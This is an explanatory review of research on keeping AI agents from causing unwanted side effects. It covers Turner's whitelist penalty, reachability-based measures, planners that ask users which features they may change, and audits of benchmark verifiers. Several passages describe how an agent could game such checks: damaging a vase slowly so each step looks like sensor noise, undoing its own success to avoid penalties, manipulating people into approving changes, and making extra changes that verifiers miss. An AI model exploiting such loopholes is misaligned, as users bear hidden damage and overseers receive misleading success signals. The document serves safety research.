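The whitelist restricts only changes of class. A change that leaves an object in the same class is not penalized, whether or not anyone meant to permit it. In Turner's example, a strong magnet passes over a hard drive and erases the data. The drive is still classed as a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty. The designer could add a class for erased drives, but thinking of every such class in advance is much the same work as writing a prohibition list.

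A similar problem arises because Turner's classes do not depend on where an object is. One commenter worried that a robot might put a book out of reach or drop something where nobody could retrieve it. The commenter proposed a middle category of objects that the robot may move as long as they remain usable. Turner had not considered objects that become hard to retrieve, and said he would think more about this. But he was reluctant to add the category, because the agent would then have to learn what each object is for, and he expected a system with more parts to be less likely to work.

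The classes can change as the agent learns. Suppose the list does not permit floor → tiles, so the robot is penalized for breaking up a tiled floor. Later it learns to represent the floor as many separate tiles. Removing one now incurs no penalty, because the tile is still a tile, although nobody edited the list. Turner calls this an ontological crisis. He was optimistic about it at first, since one can require the old and new versions of a penalty to give the same score to the same world. But it seemed hard to prove that a whitelist would meet this requirement, even with a correct translation between the two vocabularies. Shah had a more basic doubt, and preferred not to assume that one can identify part of an AI system as its ontology.

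The new vocabulary makes the list too lax in the tiles example, whereas the new field in the student account made the old list too strict. This is because the program verifier protects every variable by default, including new ones, while Turner's agent protects only an object's membership of a class.

An agent can also lose track of an object. If it does not understand that things continue to exist when it is not looking, it may start something that will break an object, turn away, and later treat the broken object as a new one. Turner listed this as the first problem to solve for a robot with real sensors, because an object that has left the camera's view can look the same as one that no longer exists.

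A robot could also exploit the allowance for sensor noise by doing damage slowly. If σ is 0.05, a drop of 0.05 between two readings of an untouched vase is normal. A robot that widened a crack in the vase slowly enough to lower "vase" by 0.05 at each step would take 15 steps to cause the 0.75 drop that a sudden break causes at once. Each step would look like noise, so the robot would avoid most of the penalty. Turner noted that the loophole closes if the agent's beliefs are accurate enough to need no allowance. Adding up the changes over a longer period might also help, although it would make harmless long-term drift look like damage.

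### Offsetting

*Offsetting* means doing damage to cancel out a good result. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so rescuing it makes the world differ from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty for the difference at every step. To avoid further penalties, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

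Turner claimed that whitelisting avoids this. He seems to be right about the vase, because his penalty applies only when a change happens. Once the robot has taken the vase off the belt, it gains nothing by putting it back.

It is less clear that the whitelist avoids offsetting when success has distant consequences. Demski thought a penalty on immediate effects would not cover vases that fall over after the agent has finished. Demski also thought a penalty on long-term effects might lead the agent to cure a patient and then kill him, since a living patient will eventually cause many changes that are not on the list. Another commenter shared the doubt about offsetting, since the whitelist would have to include every important long-term consequence of reaching the goal, such as longer lives.

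Turner replied that the real cause is clinginess. Cured people go on to break things, but an agent that is not penalized for other people's actions has no reason to prevent this. The reply works when the damage results from someone else's choice, but not when a dam works as intended and turns a meadow into a marsh over ten years, because nobody else's decision causes that change. Unless the whitelist permits meadow → marsh, a far-sighted agent has a reason to undo its own work.

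### Complex tasks and more capable agents

Another objection concerned tasks for which nobody knows in advance what the agent should do. A commenter expected a whitelist to make the agent useless on such tasks, or at least to stop it from finding solutions its designers had not foreseen. Turner considered this problem fairly benign if the agent can ask permission to make an unlisted change. In the original post, he had warned that a whitelist could leave people in a "tolerable yet sub-optimal future" unless they could extend it after training. He added that the agent should be indifferent to whether people approve an extension, since otherwise it might manipulate them into agreeing.

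He was more worried that an intelligent agent would satisfy the list and still do harm, by combining permitted changes or exploiting technicalities in how it recognizes objects. The coat and the rags are a small example. Better planning makes every careless entry more dangerous, because a planner that considers a thousand steps can choose from many more such combinations, including ones that a planner considering three steps could miss.

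Turner wrote that whitelisting contributes to AI safety in the short and medium term, but that he was sceptical about its "robustness to scale". Demski objected to the first claim, which he took to mean that the method would help with housecleaning robots but stop working somewhere before superintelligence. He feared that a large literature on such methods would give people a false sense of security. Turner answered that he had pointed out where the method breaks down, and that most research has to proceed through incomplete solutions. Demski later apologized for his tone and said he would not have objected if Turner had presented the idea as something interesting that does not work.

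Another commenter asked whether avoiding side effects would matter in the long run. Carrying out orders such as "make money" or "win this war" necessarily has many effects, and an agent needs a detailed model of its user's values to choose among them. An agent with such a model can also avoid breaking vases without a separate penalty. Turner replied that the penalty is there in case the model is wrong. That is a good reason for a second safeguard, but a whitelist short enough to catch the model's errors would also block most ways of winning a war or making money.

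Turner has since added a note to the start of the post on his website, saying that it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he calls a misconception. Much of this discussion makes the same assumption. He now thinks a reward mainly determines how training changes a system, and that the system need not end up pursuing the reward. The arguments about locked cupboards therefore apply most directly to an agent that plans to maximise its score. A neural network trained with the same penalty might be less clingy than they suggest, or it might fail to learn the whitelist. The grid-world results do not depend on this question, because they record what the agents did.

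### Measures without a list

Turner came to suspect that a good solution would have far fewer parameters than a whitelist, perhaps none. Krakovna and colleagues had already proposed a penalty that needs no list, *relative reachability*. It charges the agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, where travel time does not matter and actions have certain results, R is 1 if the agent can reach y and 0 if it cannot. The deviation of the current state s from the baseline state s′ is then

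d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all states x and |S| is the number of states.

The room with ten yes-or-no features has 2^10 = 1,024 states. Suppose the robot can reverse every change except breaking the vase. Opening the door then adds no penalty, even though doors are not on any list. Breaking the vase makes the 512 states with a whole vase unreachable, so d_RR is 512/1,024 = 0.5. If soaking the carpet is also irreversible, doing so after breaking the vase leaves only 256 states reachable and raises d_RR to 0.75.

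An older measure, which depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum of 1 at the first irreversible damage. An agent that has to break one vase then has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability improves on this, but in this simple version each further loss adds half as much penalty as the one before. In a room with ten vases that nobody can mend, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking the first and less than 0.001 for breaking the tenth.

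*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner developed with colleagues, replaces reachable states with a set of other tasks. Each task has a reward function r, and V_r(s) is the most reward that the agent could earn on it from state s. With 𝓡 for the set of reward functions, the deviation is

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies when the agent becomes better at the other tasks as well as when it becomes worse. The agent loses points for breaking a vase, which reduces the reward it could get on any task that needs a whole vase, and for stealing a master key, which increases the reward it could get on many tasks.

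The two measures still need a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Each change is then penalized only once, so an agent that has rescued the vase gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also simulates how events would continue from both states if the agent did nothing more. With this baseline, both measures avoided interference and offsetting in the researchers' small grid worlds, and also distinguished larger damage from smaller.

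In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on four tasks in a much more complex setting. Their motivating example is a factory robot that should assemble widgets without spilling paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring workers. The designers cannot write all of this into the reward. But in earlier toy environments, an agent that preserved its ability to earn many randomly generated rewards often preserved its ability to earn the true one. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) groups such methods with restrictions on an agent's actions and penalties for leaving a baseline. It proposes two complementary approaches: learning from user feedback and changing the environment to make side effects less likely.

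Replacing the whitelist with relative reachability also gives up some control. A whitelist can permit broken eggs and forbid broken vases, while relative reachability penalizes both as irreversible losses. Turner also pointed out that, because of entropy, an agent may never be able to return the universe to exactly the same configuration, so strictly speaking even opening and closing a door is irreversible. Someone therefore still has to choose a vocabulary for describing the world in which a door that has been opened and closed counts as unchanged.

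## Treating every unlisted feature as locked, and asking the user

Turner's whitelist penalizes unlisted effects. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues made the restrictive default a hard constraint instead. This can leave their agent with a slow plan or no plan, so the agent can ask the user for more permissions. Asking about every feature would be "unbearably tedious", so most of their work is about choosing which questions to ask.

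### Free, locked and unknown features

The agent plans in a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′|s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward r(s, a), a starting state s₀ and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average from s₀. The process is *factored* if each state is a list of feature values, such as "robot in the corner, door 1 open, carpet clean". The agent knows this whole model, including what every action does, but it does not know which changes the user would object to. It sorts the features into three classes:

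- **free**: the agent knows that it may change the feature
- **locked**: the agent knows that it must never change the feature
- **unknown**: the agent does not know whether the user considers the feature free or locked

The agent treats an unknown feature as locked until the user answers a question about it. A restrictive default normally makes a list of prohibitions redundant, but here the list of locked features is still useful because the agent doesn't need to ask about the features on it.

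The planner looks for the best policy that changes only free features, which Zhang and colleagues call *safely optimal*. For every state s and action a, let x(s, a) be the *occupancy*, the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The planner solves a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient methods exist:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to

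Σ x(s′, a′) over all a′ = γ · Σ x(s, a) · T(s′|s, a) + δ(s′, s₀), for every state s′

x(s, a) = 0, for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value

The first constraint makes the agent leave each state as often as it arrives there. The term δ(s′, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The second constraint is the restrictive default, and it applies the freeze at every step rather than only to the final state.

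### Which features are worth asking about

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a robot starts in the corner of an office and has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The office has a clean carpet, three boxes and three doors, of which only door 1 is open. The robot knows that it may change its own location and the switch, but not whether it may change anything else, and the boxes might contain something fragile. The table lists the possible routes with made-up step counts. The fifth route was also added for this report, because the 2018 method improves a safe plan the robot already has.

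| Route | Steps | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Across the carpet | 10 | Carpet |
| 2. Through door 1, moving box 1 | 12 | Box 1, door 2 |
| 3. Through door 1, moving box 2 | 13 | Box 2, door 2 |
| 4. Through door 1, round all the boxes | 20 | Door 2 |
| 5. A long detour | 30 | None |

A feature is *relevant* if the best plan would change it under some combination of permissions. To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if nothing were locked. This gives route 1, so the carpet is relevant. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which gives route 2 and adds box 1 and door 2 to the relevant features. Locking box 1 as well gives route 3 and adds box 2. The robot continues until it has tried locking every combination of the relevant features it has found.

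Each of these four features can be locked or free, which gives 16 cases, but the robot needs to solve only five planning problems. For example, route 1 is best whenever the carpet is free, whatever else is locked, which settles eight of the 16 cases. Box 3 and door 3 never appear in a best plan, so the robot has no reason to mention them. In the worst case, the number of planning problems still doubles with each relevant feature, but irrelevant features don't increase it.

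### Choosing a question by its worst-case regret

The robot may interrupt the user once and ask about at most k features. The user says of each one whether it is free. Let q be the set of features in the question, c the set of features that the user really considers free, and u(q, c) the value of the robot's best safe policy after the answer. The robot can use a feature only if it asked about it and the user said yes. Its *regret* for asking q instead of another question q′ is u(q′, c) − u(q, c), and the *maximum regret* of q is

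MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

The robot asks the question with the lowest maximum regret. In the office, with k = 2 and a loss of one point per step, the six possible questions compare as follows:

| Question about | Worst case: the user permits only | Steps after this question | Steps after the best other question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Box 1 and door 2 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
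| Carpet and box 1 | Box 1 and door 2 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Carpet and box 2 | Box 1 and door 2 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Door 2 and box 1 | Carpet | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Door 2 and box 2 | Carpet | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Box 1 and box 2 | Carpet | 30 | 10 | 20 |

So the robot asks about the carpet and door 2. Permission to move a box is useless without permission to open door 2, and the calculation accounts for this automatically.

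The robot chooses its question by regret rather than by worst outcome, because the worst outcome is the same for all six questions. If the user refuses everything, the robot takes the 30-step detour whatever it asked. This case adds no regret, because no other question would have helped. The method also needs no estimate of how likely the user is to say yes.

With many features, computing such a table row by row takes too long. Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot can skip some rows. The worst case for the question "door 2 and box 1" is a user who permits only the carpet. Any other question that omits the carpet does at least as badly with that user, so the robot can skip the last two rows.

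They tested the algorithm in 1,500 randomly generated rooms on a 6 × 6 grid, with the switch in the corner opposite the robot. Crossing any of the ten carpets had a cost of 0, while every other square had a random cost between 0 and 1. The robot therefore usually preferred the carpets, but did not know which ones it was allowed to dirty. Two edges of the room never had carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. They compared the algorithm with an exhaustive search, a greedy heuristic, random questions and asking no question. They scaled maximum regret so that 0 was the lowest possible value and 1 was the value for a useless question. The algorithm always matched the exhaustive search on this scale and took much less time as k grew.

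The greedy heuristic repeatedly adds the features of whichever plan the robot would most regret missing. It did well for small k but fell behind as k increased, with the largest gap at k = 4 and ten relevant features. In a three-carpet example from the presentation slides, where Zhang and colleagues set k to 2, the greedy question has a maximum regret of 10 and the best question has 1. The greedy robot asks only about the two carpets along the fastest route, so it learns too little about the alternatives.

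These results are more informative about computing time than about safety. The algorithm provably minimises the quantity on the scale, so it was guaranteed to score 0, and no person answered any of the questions. The experiment does show that simpler methods can choose noticeably worse questions, although every method did well when k was close to the number of unknown features, since there was little left to choose.

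### Searching for a safe plan or a proof that there is none

Without the detour, the robot in the office has no safe plan to improve on. Zhang and colleagues took up this case in 2020. They also required the policy to reach the goal, since otherwise the robot could satisfy the constraint by staying in its corner. The robot asks about one feature at a time and stops when it has found a safe plan or proved that none exists. It tries to minimise the expected number of questions, so it needs, for each unknown feature, a probability p that the user considers that feature free.

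Their office has routes 1, 2 and 3 only. If the user permits the carpet, the robot can stop after one question. Suppose the user refuses. Both remaining routes need door 2, one of them also needs box 1, and the other also needs box 2. Zhang and colleagues work through an abstract problem of this shape, with p = 0.5 for the shared feature and p = 0.6 for the other two. Asking about a box first seems natural, because the user is more likely to agree, but it leads to 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first leads to

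1 + 0.5 · (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

If the door is locked, the robot has its proof after one question. If the door is free, the robot needs a second question about one box, and a third only if the user refuses that box.

To choose well in larger problems, the robot keeps two collections of sets. One contains the features that each route would change, here {door 2, box 1} and {door 2, box 2}. The other contains the minimal *blocking sets*, whose features would close every route if they were all locked, here {door 2} and {box 1, box 2}. A safe plan exists once the user has freed at least one feature in every blocking set, and no safe plan exists once the user has locked at least one feature on every route. A yes makes progress towards the first outcome and a no towards the second, so the robot scores each feature f by

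p · (share of blocking sets that contain f) + (1 − p) · (share of routes that contain f)

The door scores 0.5 · 1/2 + 0.5 · 2/2 = 0.75, and each box scores 0.6 · 1/2 + 0.4 · 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

This score leaves out the probability that a safe plan exists. If p is 0.9 for the door and 0.1 for each box, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second heuristic takes the probability of each outcome into account. With it, the robot asks about the boxes first, because two refusals would settle whether a safe plan exists, and needs only 2.09 questions on average.

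There seems to be a mistake in how Zhang and colleagues compute the blocking sets. They take the sets that contain exactly one of the features each plan needs, which works in the office but not in general. Suppose one plan needs the door and the lamp, another the lamp and the drawer, and a third the door and the drawer. Locking any two of the three features blocks all the plans, but no set contains exactly one feature from each plan. The robot would find no blocking sets and conclude, before asking anything, that a safe plan exists. The linear program would then fail to produce a plan, so the robot would not damage anything, but it would have stopped asking too early. Using the linear program to decide when to stop, as they did in their largest experiment, avoids this.

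The first experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets, random probabilities, and 200 trials per setting. Both heuristics needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds per question to compute with 14 carpets. They also beat simpler rules, such as asking about the route most likely to be safe. A second experiment varied the probabilities. Rules aimed at only one outcome did well when that outcome was likely, while the two heuristics did well throughout. In a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, where the best strategy was impractical to compute, the second heuristic came closest to a robot that already knew the answers and asked only the necessary questions.

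In all of these trials, the robot knew the correct probability for each carpet. A robot in a new building would have to guess, and a bad guess would lead it to ask extra questions. Its behaviour would be no less safe, because the probabilities affect only what it asks.

### Turner's comparison and a possible reply

A commenter asked Turner what advantages his whitelist had over the 2018 method. Turner credited Zhang and colleagues with guaranteeing that the agent obeys its list, which a penalty does not do. But he objected that someone has to list every possible side effect first, and that it is unclear how to do this outside a toy world. A door may be open, closed, unlocked or slightly ajar, and the number of features and values grows quickly as the surroundings become more complex. His own agent only has to divide what it sees into objects.

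The method's most serious weakness is that Zhang and colleagues assume somebody supplies the features and the user understands them. An effect without a feature is neither locked nor unknown, so the agent can cause it without asking. Someone must still write the list of features, but Zhang and colleagues could reply that Turner's classes also miss changes, such as the erased hard drive, and that the agent asks the user only about the features that affect the plan.

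Turner also noted that his agent can accept an unlisted effect for a large reward and can act when no perfect outcome is available. The reply to this point is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues leave that decision to the user, so nobody has to find a penalty that suits both vases and omelettes. Turner also doubted whether the method could handle chance, which the 2020 paper partly addresses. If the outcomes of actions are uncertain, the planner can limit the time it expects to spend in forbidden states instead of requiring that time to be zero.

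Turner's worry about clinginess is more serious here. The linear program forbids *states* in which a locked feature has changed, whoever changed it. The 2020 paper avoids the problem by assuming that only the robot changes anything. If a child may open door 3, a policy must stop the child to satisfy the constraint, and if no policy can, the program has no solution. Turner's agent would interfere when doing so reduced its reward by less than the penalty, but this one would have to interfere regardless. Restricting the constraint to changes the robot causes would help, but it would raise the difficulties over responsibility that Turner ran into.

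Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that the agent stops work if every plan has a forbidden side effect. They argue that the user may prefer some dirt on a rug if keeping it clean takes ten times as long. Their agent instead has a *slack*, the amount of task reward it may give up to reduce side effects. With a slack of 5 steps and a fastest route of 10, it may take up to 15 steps to keep the rug clean. This rule is sensible for the mild side effects they have in mind, but it would be a poor one for protecting a box of glassware. They exclude catastrophic effects from their method.

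### Wrong answers and answers that depend on context

The safety guarantee also depends on the user's answers. A mistaken no wastes time, while a mistaken yes moves a feature into the free class, and the agent will never ask about it again. The user may also answer sincerely but misunderstand the robot. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches but has confused the switches. Any reward that looks right to her sends the robot to the unsafe state. The paper therefore represents her expectations in terms of states, such as zero occupancy for the unsafe one, and has the robot infer these expectations from her reward and ask about them. She can correctly answer a question about the outcome ("may I end up there?") despite her confusion, but not a question about the switch.

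Even a careful user cannot give a correct yes or no about one feature if the answer depends on another. Zhang and colleagues mention interior doors that may stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed. Suppose the robot asks about door 2 and door 3 separately, and the user permits each because she imagines the other one closed. The robot may then open both and let the cat escape. Their method assumes that the answer for one feature does not depend on any other, so ten yes-or-no features need at most ten questions. Ten features form 45 pairs, however, and up to 1,024 complete combinations to ask about.

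The 2018 paper works out one exception, a *revertible* feature, which the robot may change as long as it restores the initial value by the end. The robot can then ask whether it may leave a door open or only whether it may open it temporarily. In the paper's test, the greedy heuristic used both parts of its question to ask about door 2. The minimax-regret algorithm asked about door 2 and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step and knowing about the carpet was more useful. For more complicated conditions, the paper suggests simplifying in the safe direction, for instance by treating a door as revertible even if the user would sometimes let it stay open.

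Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use no list of features. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, where some mistakes are irreparable. When it meets a situation unlike any it has seen, it asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The agent can transfer what it learns to similar situations. They prove that, over T steps, both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than T, so the agent asks less often over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) covered only how to avoid catastrophe and did not require the agent to earn reward.

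A mentor who sees the whole situation can take both doors and the cat into account. But the agent needs a measure of distance that puts situations with a rubber mat far enough from those with a silk carpet. The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations take more dimensions to describe. With n dimensions, the bound on lost reward over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the bound over a million steps is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10.

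### The cost of asking

Zhang and colleagues measure the user's effort by counting features, and the 2018 robot can interrupt the user only once. The regret criterion comes from earlier research on learning a user's rewards, where a few questions often provide most of the information needed. In the experiments in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), one method asked nothing about most of 1,000 possible state-action pairs and up to eight questions about a few important ones. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions, but needed more to prove that the policy was near-optimal. A robot that keeps asking until it has proof may therefore continue to interrupt its user long after it has found a good plan.

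Some questions also take more work to answer than others. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose between several forms of feedback, including approval of single actions, corrections, demonstrations and the direction of the user's gaze. Each form takes some effort from the user and has a probability that the user will provide it. In simulations, the robot needed the least feedback to learn to avoid side effects when it received corrections, but a person has to watch the robot constantly to give them. In a simulated city where some damage to the grass was unavoidable, the average travel cost was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects, 49.2 for the adaptive robot and 51.4 for a robot that knew all the penalties. Anand and Saisubramanian simulated the feedback and assumed that it is immediate and accurate.

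Anand and Saisubramanian's robot starts from the permissive default. It assumes every action is safe until feedback suggests otherwise, then applies what it has learned to similar states. The difference from Zhang and colleagues' robot matters most when no more questions are allowed. Zhang and colleagues' robot then avoids any carpet it has not asked about, even if the user would not have minded, while Anand and Saisubramanian's may drive across it unless earlier feedback about similar floors has taught it not to.

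*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) simulates a user with preferences and a budget for questions. Asking about one attribute of a plan uses one unit of the budget, as does showing the user a complete plan, while checking plans without the user uses none. The user's response to a plan ranges from strong acceptance to strong rejection, and she sometimes names one aspect that she likes or dislikes. Counting both kinds of question equally is a simplification, because reading a plan usually takes longer than answering a question about one attribute. But a response to a whole plan can cover combinations that separate questions miss. For example, the user is more likely to remember the cat if she sees that the robot's route leaves doors 2 and 3 open at the same time.

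## Automatic graders that check the requested change or every change

A user who reviews a robot's whole plan may notice an effect that nobody thought to list, but language-model agents often carry out software tasks, such as sending payments or editing records, with nobody watching. A program called a *verifier* then checks whether each run succeeded. A verifier is itself a task specification because it determines which results are acceptable, so it needs a closure rule for data the task does not mention. A verifier that checks only the requested change has a permissive default, while one that rejects every other change has a restrictive default.

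Benchmarks use verifiers to score agents, so a permissive verifier can give an agent that makes unrequested changes the same score as one that doesn't. Developers also use verifiers' results as rewards in reinforcement learning, so training doesn't penalize the changes a verifier misses.

### Sending the same payment request twice

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether two benchmarks' verifiers check the frame condition (nothing else changed) as well as the postcondition (the requested change happened). AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as a payment service and a music player, which agents operate through code. WorkArena sets office tasks in a web browser, such as filling in a form to report an incident.

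Abrich used mutation testing, which checks how good a set of tests is by putting a mistake into a working program and seeing whether any test fails. He started from the solution that the benchmark supplies for each task and changed one thing by hand. Some edits left out or altered part of the requested work, and others added a change that the task did not ask for. He ran each edited solution, inspected the resulting data with a separate program, and only then called the verifier. He needed the inspection because an edit can be harmless. For example, liking a song twice may still leave one like. He counted a pass as a false positive only if the inspection had confirmed a wrong effect.

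For AppWorld, the unrequested change was a repeat of the solution's last write (the last action that added, altered or removed data). Abrich tried this on 48 tasks from 16 templates, each of which produces three tasks with different names and amounts. The tests passed 39 runs. In 33 of those, the repeat had not increased the number of writes, so there may have been nothing to reject. The other six were confirmed false positives from two templates. In one, the agent asked coworkers for their share of a dinner and sent one of them the same request twice. In the other, the agent queued the same song twice.

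"Six of 48" is slightly misleading. Repeating the write added data in only five of the 16 templates, and the tests missed the repetition in two of those five. Tasks from the same template almost always got the same verdict, so "two of five templates" describes the result better. Neither figure estimates how often AppWorld's tests go wrong in general, because Abrich chose the edits himself.

### A restrictive list with coarse entries

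AppWorld's tests have a restrictive default for database tables. For the dinner task, they check which tables changed, so an agent that also changed an unrelated table would fail. They also check that no existing request was edited or deleted and that every expected share has a matching new request. These checks don't rule out extra new requests, because the requests table is allowed to change.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each owe $20, and the agent asks Chloe twice. The database now contains four new requests:

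Ana 20, Ben 20, Chloe 20, Chloe 20

The tests sort the new requests by recipient, with one place for each person. Chloe's second request lands in the same place as her first, which leaves

Ana 20, Ben 20, Chloe 20

This is exactly what the tests check for. The song task has the same flaw because its tests compare sets of songs, so a duplicate song doesn't change the result.

The clause *modifies this* caused a similar problem for the bank account, because it listed the whole object and so permitted changes to the owner. A list that forbids everything it omits still permits any change that fits one of its entries, so a restrictive default protects more when the entries are narrower.

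Tests can catch duplicate actions by counting changes. Abrich added one check to a copy of each template's tests. Depending on the template, the check required exactly one new payment request for each coworker who still owed money, or a queue that had grown by exactly the requested number of songs. The modified copies rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task writers recommends such counts.

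He also tried the new checks on 13 older runs by real agents that had passed the original tests, and the new checks rejected none. In one of these runs, the agent also started playing music, which the task did not ask for, and both the old and new tests accepted the run. Counting songs makes one entry more detailed, but it does not affect an entry for the music player's state.

### A warning flag that disappears

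WorkArena's verifier for forms has a different fault. It compares the saved values of the requested fields with the expected ones. For all other fields, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a warning flag if any of them changes. A run with the flag set gets no reward. The default is restrictive because this rule applies to every field that the task does not mention. But the flag exists only in the page, so it is lost when submitting the form loads a new page.

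Abrich's edited runs filled in one extra field and submitted the form. When he called the verifier once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs for which he had complete evidence. These runs cover 12 fields on two of the four forms. He had planned 84 comparisons, but the other 48 remained unresolved, some because the extra field was hidden or read-only.

The software that runs WorkArena can also call the verifier after every step, which helps but does not fully solve the problem. Abrich tested each of the 12 fields twice this way, filling it in first in one run and last in the other. The verifier caught 16 of the 24 runs and gave the other eight full reward. The result depended on the kind of field and the order. A modified verifier that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

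WorkArena's list is detailed enough, since it covers single fields, but its verifier treats a missing flag as proof that nothing changed. This amounts to a second, permissive default, which applies to missing evidence instead of unmentioned effects. The tax program in the legal example failed in the same way when a clerk forgot to enter a provision.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The two verifiers did much better with work that was missing or wrong:

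| Edit to the correct solution | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | Passed, wrong effect confirmed | Passed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| Repeated last write | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| Extra field, verifier called once | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The nine omissions that passed in WorkArena were harmless, because the field Abrich left out already had the right value. He also graded 118 correct runs with the verifier of a nearly identical task, such as one with a different amount or recipient, and the verifiers rejected every one.

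The contrast between the top and bottom halves of the table holds for these runs, but it partly reflects where Abrich looked. He discloses that he wrote all the edits after reading the verifiers' code, and in AppWorld he tried only one kind of unrequested change. He also has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder and chief executive of a company whose products include tools for checking whether an automated action had its intended effect. The code and evidence are public, so anyone can recount the results, and this interest is more likely to have influenced which weaknesses he searched for than the counts.

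A study by Sun that Abrich cites found a similar pattern with a different method. Sun altered the final data of successful runs in three benchmarks and reran the official graders, which rejected 100 of the 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed all changed data outside the task. All ten came from one benchmark, ToolSandbox, so the study is better evidence for the type of error Abrich found than for how common it is.

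### Agent-Diff and the closed-world invariant

A verifier can detect changes its author did not foresee by comparing all the data before and after a run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) presents a benchmark that does this, with 224 tasks on copies of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The benchmark saves every table of the service's database at the start and end of a run, then lists each record the run added, deleted or altered.

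The task writer describes the expected differences in *assertions*. Each assertion gives the type of change, the table, conditions on the record's fields, and the number of records that should match. The task writer also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of a record's last update. The grader then applies a *closed-world invariant*, which requires every difference between the start and end of the run to either match an assertion or involve only ignored fields. The grader counts any other difference as a side effect and fails the run.

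In the formula for a task's score, clean is 1 if the run had no side effects and 0 if it had any, and sat(a) is 1 if assertion a holds and 0 if it does not:

score = clean · Σ sat(a)

A shortened version of one of the calendar tasks shows how this works. The user wants a new calendar for an astronomy club, write access to it for a friend called Yuki, an event for a meteor-watching party, and the deletion of an old event about a cancelled rocket launch. This takes four assertions:

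1. added, calendars, name "Cosmic Voyagers HQ", 1 record
2. added, access rules, Yuki may write to the new calendar, 1 record
3. added, events, the party on the new calendar, 1 record
4. deleted, events, the rocket launch, 1 record

Now suppose that one agent does all of this, another forgets Yuki, and a third does everything but also deletes the user's dentist appointment.

| Run | Assertions satisfied | clean | Score |
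|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything, changes nothing else | 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Forgets Yuki's access | 3 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Does everything, deletes the dentist appointment | 4 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

A verifier that checked only the four assertions would give the third agent full marks. Agent-Diff scores that agent below the one that left part of the job undone. This ranking seems right for a calendar, because the user can easily give Yuki access later but may not discover the missing appointment until the dentist calls.

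Abrich's duplicates show why each assertion must also specify the number of records. If the agent creates the party twice, both events match the third assertion, so one could argue that it explains both. But the assertion requires exactly one record, so it fails when there are two, and the run cannot pass.

The entries on Agent-Diff's list can still be too coarse. A condition on a field may require an exact value or only that the value contain certain text. An assertion that requires a new message containing the word "potluck" accepts both an invitation to the potluck and a message calling it off.

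### What a comparison of snapshots leaves out

In these graders, "closed-world" covers only the database. Pysklo and colleagues deliberately left out effects such as notifications because, they argue, the agent cannot see them and they do not matter for the evaluation. In AppWorld's dinner task, the duplicate request also sent the coworker a second notification, which a person may find as annoying as the request. If no table records an effect, the grader cannot detect it, just as a broken vase goes unnoticed when the description of the room has no word for vases.

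A comparison of two snapshots also misses changes that an agent reverses before the end, like the open front door in Klassen and McIlraith's shopping example. An agent might post a confidential message in the wrong channel, notice the mistake and delete it. The final data could match the expected data even if several people had read the message.

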